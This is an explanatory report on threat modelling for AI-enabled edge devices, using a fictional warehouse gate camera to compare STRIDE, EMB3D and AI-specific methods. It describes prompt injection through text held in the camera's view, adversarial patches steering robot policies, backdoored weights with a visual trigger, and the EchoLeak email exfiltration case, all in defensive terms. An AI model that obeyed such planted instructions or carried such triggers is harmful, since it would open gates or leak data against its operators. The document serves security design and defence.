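# Threat modelling for AI-enabled embedded and edge devices

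## What is an AI-enabled edge device, and what is a threat model?

An edge device collects sensor data and processes it locally instead of sending it to a data centre. Security cameras, delivery robots, cars, drones and factory controllers are all edge devices. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly defines Internet of Things devices as having at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. An AI-enabled edge device also has an onboard model, a trained model that runs on the device and whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) are stored there. A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do to such a device and what its makers will do about it.

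One example of an AI-enabled edge device is a camera over a warehouse loading bay. This one is fictional, but every part of it is ordinary. When a lorry backs in, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text or commands) reads the pallet labels, and the gate opens if the warehouse expects the delivery. The camera holds a credential for the operator's cloud service, is connected to the warehouse network, and receives firmware and model updates separately. The operator runs 10,000 identical cameras.

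Hardware that could do this is already cheap. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, ran a vision-language model of about two billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5 with an add-on AI chip. An average request took 9.7 seconds at 6.6 watts. Most of the energy went into generating the answer, and a gate camera needs only a short one. Their fitted energy line gives about 18 joules for a 20-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) about a 672-pixel image. At 6.6 watts, that takes a little under three seconds, which is fast enough for a lorry waiting at a gate. Accuracy is more worrying. The model correctly answered only 15 of 25 gradable questions on subjects such as counts, colours and sign text, even though nobody was trying to fool it. A model tuned to pallet labels would presumably do better.

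### The parts, in the order data meets them

Light reaches the sensor first, and anyone standing in the bay controls part of what the sensor records. Preprocessing code then resizes the frame and converts it into the form the model takes. In tests by Liao and colleagues, an average picture became 1,204 visual tokens. The model runtime, the software that loads the weights and runs the model, passes the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator (also called an NPU), which is a chip or part of a chip that runs neural networks quickly. The accelerator on that Raspberry Pi has its own 8 GB of memory, so the model can be held there as well as in the device's storage, and either copy could be a target for theft. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile on-device AI, argues that protection has to cover every form in which a device stores, loads or transforms a model, not only the file the developer shipped.

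The model's output might be a pallet number and a request to open the gate. Decision code, ordinary hand-written software, checks that output against the rules its designers thought of and sends a command to the actuator, here the gate motor. The gate moves, the next frame shows its new position, and the cycle, called the perception-and-action loop, starts again. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this loop as the difference from ordinary computing, because the same perception model can be benign on its own and hazardous once its output drives a motor.

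The remaining parts determine who controls the device but don't process the camera's images. Storage holds the firmware, the weights and the logs. The boot chain is the series of programs that start the device; with secure boot, the device checks a cryptographic signature on each program before running it. Credentials are the keys and tokens the camera uses to prove its identity to the cloud. The network link connects the camera to the warehouse's other machines and to the internet. The update channel consists of the servers, keys and software that deliver new firmware or models. The loading-bay camera in effect has two update channels, and a signature check on firmware does not verify a model file that arrives through the other channel.

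Feng and colleagues sort this into four layers: physical interaction, system software, algorithms and decisions, and cloud and data. Their main point is that a failure rarely stays in the layer where it began. A false sensor reading ends up moving the gate, and a bad file on an update server can do the same.

### Three kinds of onboard model

Onboard models differ in what they can output, and this settles much of what an attacker can make them do.

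A small classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "pallet" or "no pallet". An attacker can craft an input that makes it pick the wrong label. An attacker who can disturb the memory can also corrupt the weights. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for edge AI, considers flipped bits that leave the model running and its predictions well formed, so the fault is not obvious. A classifier is not vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text or other content as an instruction. It processes a sentence on a sheet of paper only as a pattern of pixels, which may cause a wrong label but cannot give it a new task.

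A vision-language model that calls tools can read the sentence and may act on it. Its tools are functions the designers expose to it, such as "open gate" or "look up delivery", and they limit what a successful injection can achieve through the model's own output. The cause of a wrong action can be hard to establish afterwards. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attacks aimed at control may show up as perception errors. At the loading bay, the gate could open for the wrong lorry because the model misread a label or because it followed a written order. The two causes need different remedies, but a log that records only gate openings would not show which one occurred.

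Such a model also needs far more memory and responds more slowly. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) compared two human-action detectors on the same Nvidia Jetson Thor, a high-end edge computer. A pipeline that tracks body skeletons peaked at 14.5 GB of memory and took 2.54 seconds to respond, nearly all of it buffering. A 35-billion-parameter vision-language model used 101.7 GB and took 5.49 seconds. These are indicative readings from a demonstrator, not tuned benchmarks, but the memory gap is wide enough to explain why classifiers remain in use.

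The third kind is a policy that outputs motion directly, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components: a visual encoder, a language model, and a decoder that produces robot commands. Doctored images can enter through the encoder, and the language model has its known weaknesses, including prompt injection. Errors in motion also compound, because each movement changes what the robot sees next, and some of the results are irreversible. There is also very little time for a check. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts the small policy π0 at 19 decisions a second on a Jetson Thor, which is already slower than most cameras deliver frames. Any check that takes longer than about 53 milliseconds would slow the robot further.

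Attacks on policies do not need much access. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker cannot touch the weights, the training data or the instruction, and places one printed patch in the robot's view to try to steer it towards a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. The attacker may not need access to the target policy to develop a patch. Most VLAs descend from a public vision-language model, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that patches optimised on the public model substantially lowered its descendants' task success. But the effect nearly vanished on policies whose further training had rewritten the shared representation, or whose decoder smooths disturbances away step by step.

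| Attack | Small classifier | Vision-language model with tools | Motion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or patch that causes a wrong reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | No, it takes no instructions | Yes, including from text in view | Possible where it contains a language model |
| Misuse of tools through the model's output | No | Yes, as far as the tool list reaches | No, unless designers add tools |
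| Steering a movement while it is under way | No | Only if a tool commands movement | Yes |
| Theft or alteration of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Published defences cover this table unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. Theft of intellectual property accounted for about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. Adversarial inputs accounted for about a third of the attack papers, but the review found no paper on defending against them on the device. Although these figures count research papers, not incidents, they suggest that a designer will find more help with keeping the weights secret than with resisting adversarial inputs such as a misleading sticker.

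### Why the setting changes the problem

The loading-bay camera is easier to steal than a server behind locked doors, because it hangs on a wall that someone with a ladder can reach. According to Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, such exposure allows attackers to extract keys, install malicious firmware and reverse engineer the device. A long service life increases the risk. Buyers often expect connected products to last for decades, as Fagan and colleagues point out, and firmware may go unpatched for much of that time, which leaves the device vulnerable to attacks that were unknown when it was designed.

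Memory and power limit which defences a device can run. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that judged secure boot practical on microcontrollers, but found even TLS, the standard encryption for network traffic, computationally infeasible. The loading-bay camera has a more powerful computer. In the Raspberry Pi tests, the main processor was only 17% busy when the accelerator ran the model, which leaves enough capacity for encryption and signature checks, but not for a second vision-language model to check the first. When Liao and colleagues ran the model on the main processor alone, a request took 23 seconds, and under sustained load the board began to throttle from heat after about 15 minutes.

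A camera that controls a gate still has to open it when the connection is down. While offline, the camera cannot use a server to check whether a delivery looks odd, receive notice that the operator has revoked a key, or send its logs anywhere. Designers therefore have to put on the device some of the checks that a cloud service would make centrally.

The 10,000 cameras in the fleet run the same firmware and weights, so they share the same flaws. An attacker who spends three months taking one unit apart may be able to use the findings against all the others, whereas the same work on a one-off machine would rarely be worthwhile. The Mirai botnet, which Fagan and colleagues cite, was a large network of compromised connected devices that helped to prompt a US executive order on cybersecurity.

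### The threat model and its vocabulary

The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Practitioners usually start with four questions by the consultant Adam Shostack, who explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

To answer "What are we working on?", designers draw a picture of the system, often a data flow diagram. MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which applies the questions to a fictional ankle monitor, uses symbols for outside entities, running processes, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The playbook advises drawing one wherever the designers want to enforce a control.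 It also mentions crossings that are easy to miss because no official data flow runs through them: physical access to a component, a sensor that collects data from an untrusted source, and an exposed port. The loading-bay camera has the first two by design, and probably a service port as well.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that security people use "threat" for both a harmful action and the person behind it, and the question avoids this ambiguity. Aids such as STRIDE, a list of threat types, and EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, help structure the search for answers. Three terms are used to describe those answers. An asset is anything on the device, or reachable through it, whose loss, theft or misuse would cause harm. Attacker capability is what a given attacker can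 reach, know and do. An attack route is the sequence of steps from the attacker's first point of entry to an asset.

The attacker's capabilities deserve the most care, because a security claim holds only for the attacker it assumes. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes an attacker who fully controls the main operating system and wants the model weights, but who could not interfere when the device first received them. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) assumes secure boot and excludes physical attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for research, but a buyer would have no evidence that the second design works against a thief who can physically attack the device.

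Shostack gives four answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?": mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. The camera's operator could mitigate the risk by opening the gate only for deliveries on that day's list, or eliminate that threat by no longer letting the camera open the gate. The operator could also accept an occasional wrong opening, or pay an insurer to cover the loss. A measure that blocks, limits or reveals an attack is called a control.

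The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Threat Modeling Manifesto softens to "a good enough job". To answer it, the team checks whether the diagram matches the device and whether anyone carried out the fixes it decided on. The manifesto also warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. This applies to any analysis that starts from a list of assets, because an omission from the list can go unnoticed through every later step.

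### Four attackers at the loading bay

Four people with different capabilities cover most of what could happen to the camera.

- The passer-by is a driver or visitor who can put things in view, such as a printed sheet or an altered label, and watch whether the gate opens. This person has no login and never touches the camera, but can prepare at home on a public model.
- The thief of one unit has the camera on a bench, with tools and months of time. The thief can read the storage chips and probe the board, and reaches the other 9,999 cameras only through what this one gives away.
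- The network intruder already controls some other machine in the warehouse, perhaps an office PC, and can send traffic to the camera and listen to whatever it sends unencrypted.
- The supplier insider works for a company that writes the firmware, trains the model or runs the update servers, and can slip a change into something that every camera will accept as genuine.

Attackers can work together. A thief who finds a flaw by examining a stolen camera can sell the details to a network intruder who has never seen the camera.

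## Which threat-modelling methods fit such a device?

No published method covers the whole loading-bay camera. The older methods work well on its board, firmware and network, and those written for AI work well on its model. Neither group covers much of the gate, where the harm would happen. A designer has to combine methods, so it helps to know which threats each one identifies on the same device.

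### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, then considers whether each of the six could happen at each element. MITRE and MDIC also start with the diagram and then look for threats.

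Two elements of the camera illustrate this: the flow that brings new model files from the update server, and the process that runs the model.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Model-update flow | Model process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A false server poses as the update server | Another program on the camera sends gate requests in the model's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the weights in transit | Someone alters frames before the model reads them |
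| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | No record shows which model file arrived, or when | The log cannot show why the gate opened |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper copies the weights | A thief reads the weights out of memory |
| Denial of service | Availability | Repeated updates keep the camera offline | A view crowded with text keeps the model busy while a lorry waits |
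| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A malicious model file runs code with the updater's rights | A visitor's printed sheet gets the gate opened |

Most of these findings are ordinary and useful, but the last is harder to classify. Prompt injection through a printed sheet could count as tampering with the input, spoofing an order from the operator, or elevation of privilege, since a visitor ends up opening a gate that only the warehouse should open. Listing it under more than one category does no harm, but the category tends to suggest the remedy, and a poor choice can lead to a control that does not work.

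This seems to have happened in a published threat model of a real prototype. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez et al., 2025) examines a Raspberry Pi 4 in a weatherproof cabinet that classifies sounds on board and sends the results to a server over 4G. It applies the six categories to the device, the link and the server, producing 18 entries. Those for the device include cloned identities, altered models, leaked recordings and overload. The controls against theft are thorough. After every cold start, the data partitions stay encrypted until the server has checked cryptographic evidence of the device's software and released a one-time key. Sensors also detect when the case is opened or the cabinet is moved.

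Benlloch-Lopez and colleagues classify adversarial audio, which is sound crafted to make the classifier choose a wrong label, as tampering. Their controls for tampering are signed models and cryptographic hashes of the recordings. Neither would stop an attacker from playing crafted audio through a loudspeaker, because the microphone would record the sound faithfully, the hash would match, and a properly signed model would misclassify it. The researchers even plan to test these same controls with crafted audio. They do not rank the threats, and they leave the evaluation to future work, so the design has no test results to support it.

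### EMB3D

STRIDE requires the analyst to think of the threats, while EMB3D, from the US non-profit MITRE, supplies a list. As of July 2026, the current version of EMB3D was 2.0.2, released on 1 June. According to MITRE's *Getting Started* guide, the analyst ticks the device's properties in a mapping tool, which returns the associated threats. The analyst then judges which threats apply, using recorded incidents and known vulnerabilities, and chooses mitigations from three tiers: Foundational, Intermediate and Leading.

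If the loading-bay camera has a service port, MITRE's *Properties List* gives three threats for it: extraction of firmware or data, a privileged port left active, and a debug port that lets someone change memory or code. It also lists hardware faults that alter data in the camera's working memory, and denial of service through its remote updates. A team without a hardware specialist would probably miss some of these threats when working from a data flow diagram.

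MITRE's *TID-211* describes a threat to the update channel, the installation of unauthenticated firmware. It applies to devices that install firmware or software without a cryptographic integrity check, check only for transmission errors, or leave the check to a separate management machine. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the Sandworm group used this weakness to overwrite the firmware of serial-to-Ethernet gateways, leaving them disabled or beyond recovery. Secure firmware update, which MITRE's *MID-026* places in the Foundational tier, requires authentic firmware, encryption of the file or the channel, protection against rollback to insecure versions, and no updates at inopportune times.

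Suppose the camera checks signatures on firmware but not on model files. A team that counts a file of weights as "firmware or software" will find the gap, but one that regards weights as data will tick the property for signed firmware and miss it. The catalogue has no guidance on which reading is right. None of the 81 titles in MITRE's *EMB3D™ Threats Enumeration* or the 89 in MITRE's *EMB3D™ Mitigations* names a model, weights or an adversarial input, and no device property names a model, an accelerator or a sensor's input.

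Some of EMB3D's general entries still apply. For instance, an accelerator is a peripheral chip, and EMB3D lists unverified peripheral firmware as a threat. But no entry links a device's camera to the possibility that someone will hold up a sign in front of it.

### Why AI strains these methods

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) gives three reasons why threat modelling has to change for AI, especially generative AI, but they don't apply equally to the camera.

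Nondeterminism complicates threat modelling because the same input can produce different outputs. The analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures, rather than the single predictable path of ordinary software. Designers can reduce this variation by having the model always choose its most probable next token. But outputs can still vary because two frames of the same pallet rarely have identical pixels. The model may read a label correctly at noon and misread it at dusk.

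Another is what Microsoft calls instruction-following bias. Developers train models to be helpful and compliant, and the models receive data and instructions in a single stream, whereas older software generally treats untrusted input as data. This is the most serious of the three at the loading bay, because strangers supply part of the input.

The remaining reason is that tools and memory let one failure cause others. This is much less of a problem for a camera that can only look up a delivery and open a gate, and that keeps no memory between lorries, than for an office assistant with access to email and files.

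A small classifier that feeds fixed decision code takes no instructions and has no tools, so the older methods fit it better. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, similarly argues that STRIDE is sufficient for an AI agent that looks things up in an internal data store and otherwise behaves like a traditional application component.

### Methods that start from the model

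STRIDE-AI keeps the six categories and changes how the analyst arrives at them. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, borrowed a procedure from safety engineering called failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail before anyone considers an attacker. It has four steps:

1. The people responsible for each asset list its functions.
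2. The team notes what each function depends on, including the functions of other assets.
3. The team records the defects that could impair each function, with their causes and effects. These are the failure modes.
4. A security analyst maps the failure modes to threats.

The assets come from the whole life of the model, and Mauri and Damiani sort them into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts.

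The camera's deployed model is meant to report the number on a pallet label. This depends on a clear view and on a training set that included labels photographed at night and in the rain. Mauri and Damiani supply questions for finding failure modes, and two are most useful here. The first is how the asset could fail to perform its intended function, which the model could do by misreading the label. The second is how the asset could perform an unintended function, which the model could do by following an order written on a sheet of paper. Answering these questions therefore reveals prompt injection as a failure mode, even to people who have never heard the term. It also reveals mud on a label, which has the same effect on the gate as a deliberate alteration.

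The second step also leads analysts to the training data, which a diagram of the camera alone would leave out. The supplier insider could do damage there. Analysts will probably miss a debug port on the camera's board, however, unless someone lists the board as an asset. The method is also laborious, because every asset needs its own list of functions.

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) describe an asset-centric method developed at Intel. They object that existing frameworks make the defender trace one attack at a time down through the product, checking whether each step is possible, and then start again for the next attack. They propose working upwards from the vulnerabilities in the team's existing threat model, both conventional and AI-specific. The team records once what each vulnerability would allow an attacker to do to each AI asset. When a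 new attack appears, the team compares its requirements with that record.

The eight types of asset are inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, validation or monitoring criteria, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters, the settings that govern a model's design and training. An attacker can have nine capabilities over these assets. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset to noticing only that something has used it. Four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is withholding the asset.

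The most useful of these capabilities for the camera is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. A passer-by can put anything on a printed sheet, and so contribute to the model's input and influence its output, but cannot see the operator's instructions to the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identify "contribute" as the capability that makes prompt injection possible. A thief who copies unencrypted weights through the service port can inspect the model parameters in full. A network intruder who replaces an unsigned model file can change them arbitrarily, a capability that includes most of the weaker ones.

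The method also suits a maker who buys in a base model, because the team has to write down and justify its assumptions about components it cannot examine. For the camera, one such assumption might be that nobody outside the supplier contributed images to the training set. But the eight types cover only the AI system. They include outputs, which can include a request to open the gate, but not the gate itself, the goods behind it or anyone standing under it. The case study by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues is an enterprise system that retrieves documents for a language model, so the method has yet to be shown useful for a machine with moving parts.

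MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO can supplement either approach. ATLAS is a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, and belongs to the attack-by-attack family that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues criticise. It does help readers judge the evidence for each technique. Christian Schneider, a security consultant, reports in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (2026) that version 5.0.0, from October 2025, introduced three maturity labels. A technique is "feasible" if research has shown it, "demonstrated" if it worked in a red-team exercise, and "realized" if someone has observed it in a real incident. The labels don't indicate how much harm a technique would cause.

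Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which divides a system of AI agents into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the applications that people use. It works best as a checklist after the other analysis is done. For the camera, the evaluation and observability layer would prompt the team to consider whether an attacker could falsify monitoring data. The infrastructure layer is less useful because the threats Huang lists there, such as malicious container images and attacks on Kubernetes (a system for managing software across servers), fit a data centre better than a wall-mounted camera.

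### Does STRIDE miss attacks made of several steps?

The best-known criticism of STRIDE in this area is that analysts tend to apply it to one element at a time. Schneider (2026) argues in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that every component can pass its review while the system as a whole remains open to attack. His example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot. According to his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in June 2025 that invisible text in an email could make the assistant leak data without anyone clicking on anything.

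Schneider imagines a component-by-component review of a similar assistant. The mailbox requires authentication, a filter checks retrieved content, only authorised people can access the model's settings, and the tools are on an approved list. Every component passes the review, but the attack still works because it uses each one as designed.

The camera would pass the same component-by-component review. The sensor records what is in front of it. The model file is genuine, and the model can call only its two tools. The decision code accepts requests only from the model and checks that the pallet number is on the day's list. The motor runs only on commands from the decision code. But if a visitor holds up a sheet that the model treats as an instruction, and the model requests an opening for a delivery that is due that day, the gate opens for the wrong person even though no component has malfunctioned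 in a way its own review would catch.

Schneider himself replies to this criticism. In the later article he writes that "STRIDE itself isn't the problem" and blames the naive practice of applying it to one component at a time. The earlier article already contains the remedy, which is to apply the six categories to the whole path. This works for the camera. When the route from the visitor's sheet to the gate motor is treated as a whole, elevation of privilege is obvious, because a person with no authority has opened the gate.

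The reply is correct, but the analyst has to think of the route before applying the six categories to it, and the categories don't help with finding it. A careful analyst might also catch the problem within the element-by-element procedure by drawing a trust boundary at the lens and examining what crosses it.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Schneider's review is an invented example, he sells threat-modelling workshops, and he supplies both the criticism and the reply. A proper test would compare what two teams find in the same system.

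The audio study offers a small independent example. Benlloch-Lopez and colleagues list the alteration of stored model versions as a threat to the server. For the device, they rely on signatures to keep out malicious models, and they suggest that the server could sign them. If the server holds the signing key, an attacker who controls the server can sign a malicious model that every device will accept. The paper contains both parts of this attack, but its written analysis does not connect them, even though it includes an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps.

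For the loading-bay camera, a sensible combination would be EMB3D for the board and the update channel, the asset-centric capabilities for the model, and STRIDE for each complete route from the lens to the gate. STRIDE-AI is worth the extra work if the maker trains the model in-house.

| Method | Starting point | Output | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elements of a data flow diagram | Threats in six categories | Routes across several elements, unless the analyst traces them first |
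| EMB3D | Properties of the device | Known threats and tiered mitigations | The model, its weights and misleading things in view |
| STRIDE-AI | Functions of machine-learning assets | Failure modes mapped to threats | Ports, chips and other hardware that nobody lists as an asset |
| Asset-centric method | AI assets and known vulnerabilities | What each vulnerability lets an attacker do to each asset | The gate, the goods and the people nearby |
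| ATLAS | Known attacks on AI | Techniques with the evidence for each | Severity, and how a technique applies to this camera |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | A check for forgotten layers | Physical access to the device |

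## What on the device is worth protecting?

The gate is the obvious asset at the loading bay, because goods can be stolen if it opens for the wrong person. Other attackers might want the footage, a copy of the model, or access to the warehouse network through the camera. According to Exein's *Threat modeling physical AI* (2026), a device with an onboard model has more assets than most teams expect. Exein sells security software for such devices, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize this, but the claim is true of this camera.

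For each asset, designers need to know which property matters. Secrecy means outsiders can't read the asset, integrity means they can't change it, and availability means it works when someone needs it. A device that moves things also has to be physically safe.

| Asset | Property that matters | Where it resides | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and keys | Mostly secrecy | Camera's storage or a security chip; the supplier keeps the update-signing key | Access to the cloud service in the camera's name |
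| Network position | Integrity | The camera's connection, and other machines' trust in it | A starting point for reaching those machines |
| Authority over the gate | Physical safety, integrity, availability | Decision code, gate driver and motor | An open gate, a blocked bay or an injured person |
| Weights | Secrecy and integrity | Storage, working memory and the accelerator's memory | A copy of the model, or a model that errs on cue |
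| Update channel | Integrity, availability | Update servers, keys and the camera's updater | Control of what the camera installs next |
| Sensed data | Secrecy, integrity | Memory, recordings and cloud copies | Knowledge of goods, drivers and routines |
| Correctness of outputs | Integrity | In no single component | A wrong decision by a camera that seems healthy |
| Stored context | Integrity | Camera's storage | Influence over every later decision |
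| Logs | Integrity, availability | Camera and cloud | A way to hide what happened |
| The fleet | Integrity, availability | Shared keys, firmware, weights and servers | The same result at up to 10,000 gates |

The camera checks firmware signatures with a public key. Anyone may read this key, but an attacker who replaced it could make the camera accept the attacker's firmware as genuine. PSA Certified's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022), a template for evaluating the security of network cameras, therefore requires integrity and authenticity for the firmware certificate but not secrecy. The private key that makes the signatures must be kept secret. It never leaves the supplier, but it belongs on the list because anyone who obtains it can sign firmware that the camera will accept.

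The camera's position on the network is valuable to an attacker even if the camera holds nothing worth stealing. PSA Certified also counts computing power, bandwidth and storage as assets, since an attacker can use them to attack other devices, mine cryptocurrency or store illegal files. Warehouse staff might not notice this misuse, because the gate would still open for the right lorries.

The gate's properties can conflict. If it opens whenever the camera fails, it won't trap anyone, but a thief only has to break the camera to get through. Keeping it shut stops the thief but lets a simple fault block the bay. In its general AI guidance, Microsoft recommends asking which actions the system should never take. One obvious answer here is closing the gate on a person, whether the cause is an attack or a fault.

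Stored footage is more sensitive than live footage. The *Cybersecurity reference guide* from camera maker Axis usually classifies live video as private to one part of an organisation, but recordings as restricted to selected people. This makes sense at the loading bay, where any driver can see what is happening, but a month of recordings shows when valuable goods arrive and who is on duty.

The correctness of the model's outputs is the hardest asset to locate because it depends on the camera's view, the preprocessing, the weights and the instructions. The outputs can be wrong even when every file on the camera is intact. Exein considers a device compromised if an attacker can silently degrade its perception, even if no data leaves it. Microsoft says teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, but gives no figures.

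Stored context is whatever the device saves and later feeds to the model. Exein warns that a single instruction planted in stored data can return to the model in every later cycle. The loading-bay camera keeps no memory between lorries, but it stores the operator's instructions, the descriptions of its two tools, and an offline copy of the day's delivery list. An altered instruction would affect every lorry until someone found it.

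### Theft and alteration of the weights have different victims

If a thief copies the weights, the vendor loses a trade secret, and a competitor may get a trained model without paying for the training. The warehouse would probably notice nothing. An attacker who alters the weights may leave the vendor's secret safe but can make the warehouse's camera fail when a chosen trigger appears, such as by accepting any label with a small blue star as an expected delivery.

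These losses also need different controls. A signature reveals changes to the weights but doesn't hide them. Hiding them requires encryption, which may not reveal changes without an integrity check. The vendor has more reason to pay for encryption, and the warehouse has more reason to pay for the signature check, but the vendor designs the camera. A buyer who is told that "the model is protected" should therefore ask which protection the vendor means.

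Theft of the weights can harm the warehouse as well as the vendor. With a copy, an attacker can test misleading labels at home before trying one at the gate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also point out that weights partly memorise their training data. If the vendor trained the model on footage from this warehouse, the theft could expose some of the warehouse's information.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) calls this a shared risk because the provider's model runs on equipment the customer controls. A thief can take the weights from storage, or from a compromised process that holds them decrypted while the model runs. Encrypting storage prevents only the first kind of theft. Microsoft adds that a provider's intellectual property can include the software that handles the weights. For this camera, that might be preprocessing code tuned to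 creased pallet labels.

### How the assets depend on one another

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from those that serve as stepping stones to others. In their example, the key to an encrypted file of personal data has no value of its own, but an attacker needs it to read the file. At the loading bay, the update-signing key is a stepping stone to the gate, among other assets.

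A dependency graph records these links. In the graph for this camera, an arrow from one asset to another means that control of the first gives some control of the second:

- Update-signing key → firmware
- Firmware → gate driver, credentials, weights, stored context, images, logs and model outputs
- Credentials → network access, meaning the warehouse network and the cloud service
- Model-update server → weights
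- Weights, stored context and images → model outputs
- Model outputs → gate driver, within the limits of the decision code

Following the arrows from each asset as far as they go, and counting the assets reached, shows which one exposes the most others. The signing key leads to nine others and the firmware to eight. The model-update server leads to three: the weights, the outputs and the gate driver. The credentials lead only to network access, and the gate driver leads to no other asset. PSA Certified similarly lists "All" assets as indirectly threatened when an attacker exploits the firmware. The signing key is also valid for the whole fleet, so it leads to those nine assets on each of 10,000 devices.

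Counting by hand works for 11 assets but not for a company network. Sawilla and Ou, in *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs*, adapted Google's PageRank to score assets in larger networks. PageRank gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In the adapted version, an asset scores highly if other important things depend on it. More recently, Al-Eiadeh and Abdallah (2025), in *PR-DRA*, used PageRank to help defenders divide a security budget.

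Counting the arrows is misleading because they differ in strength. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that an attacker's control typically weakens from one asset to the next. Someone who controls the firmware can move the gate at will, while someone who controls only the model's outputs can open it only for deliveries on the day's list. The arrow from firmware to credentials can also be weaker than it looks. PSA Certified requires a key store that lets an application use keys without being able to compromise them. An attacker who took over the application could then impersonate the camera while they controlled the application, but could not extract the credential.

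The count also says nothing about harm. The gate driver has a count of zero, yet it is where someone could get hurt.

Protecting the best-connected asset does not close every route either. *SecID* (2026) shows this inside chips. It looks for secondary assets, which are internal signals through which an attack on a secret can pass. When the researchers blocked selected signals one at a time, a formal verification tool found another path to the secret in every case. On the camera, perfectly protecting the signing key would likewise leave open the route from the model-update server through the weights to the gate.

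### How teams draw up the list

Arm's *five steps to successful threat modelling* puts the asset list in the first step, together with the use case and the people and systems outside the device. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) reports that when assets are identified late, fixes are often delayed until after the chip has been made, when they cost far more.

The list of assets depends heavily on who helps write it, as *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021) acknowledges. At this warehouse, the vendor's engineers would probably name the weights and the manager would name the gate. A worker in the bay might be the first to mention being filmed all day. *STORE* (2019), a method for working out security requirements, recommends interviewing or brainstorming with everyone with a stake in the system, then looking at the assets from the attacker's point of view.

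Brainstorming alone tends to miss things. *AsIf* (Rosenstatter, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) proposes working upwards from the device's casing. The analyst inspects every physical port, button and switch, records the network traffic and scans for active services, then builds a tree that links each service to the physical interface beneath it. On one industrial controller, this exposed protocols missing from the documentation. The method finds interfaces rather than assets, but the analyst can then ask what someone could reach through each unexpected interface. *AsIf* also uses separate diagrams for different phases of the device's life, because a service port that should be off during operation may have to be on during maintenance.

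The evidence that the method helps is encouraging but limited. Twelve security experts watched an introductory video and then answered a questionnaire. Of the 11 who answered the question about adoption, seven said they would consider using the method. One expert pointed out that it suits existing devices better than new ones, where designers are still choosing the interfaces.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, a tool that extracts the assets from a user's drawing of the system. The tool provides 72 labelled symbols for AI assets, taken from a list by the EU's cybersecurity agency. In a test with seven people who had no security background, four found all the threats that experts considered relevant. One of the four was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets.

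The same study includes a warning that filters can hide assets. For a law firm, the tool found ten assets but displayed only four, because the firm had chosen confidentiality as its main goal. That was sensible for a firm whose staff check every letter before it goes out, but if a warehouse made the same choice, the tool could leave its gate off the list.

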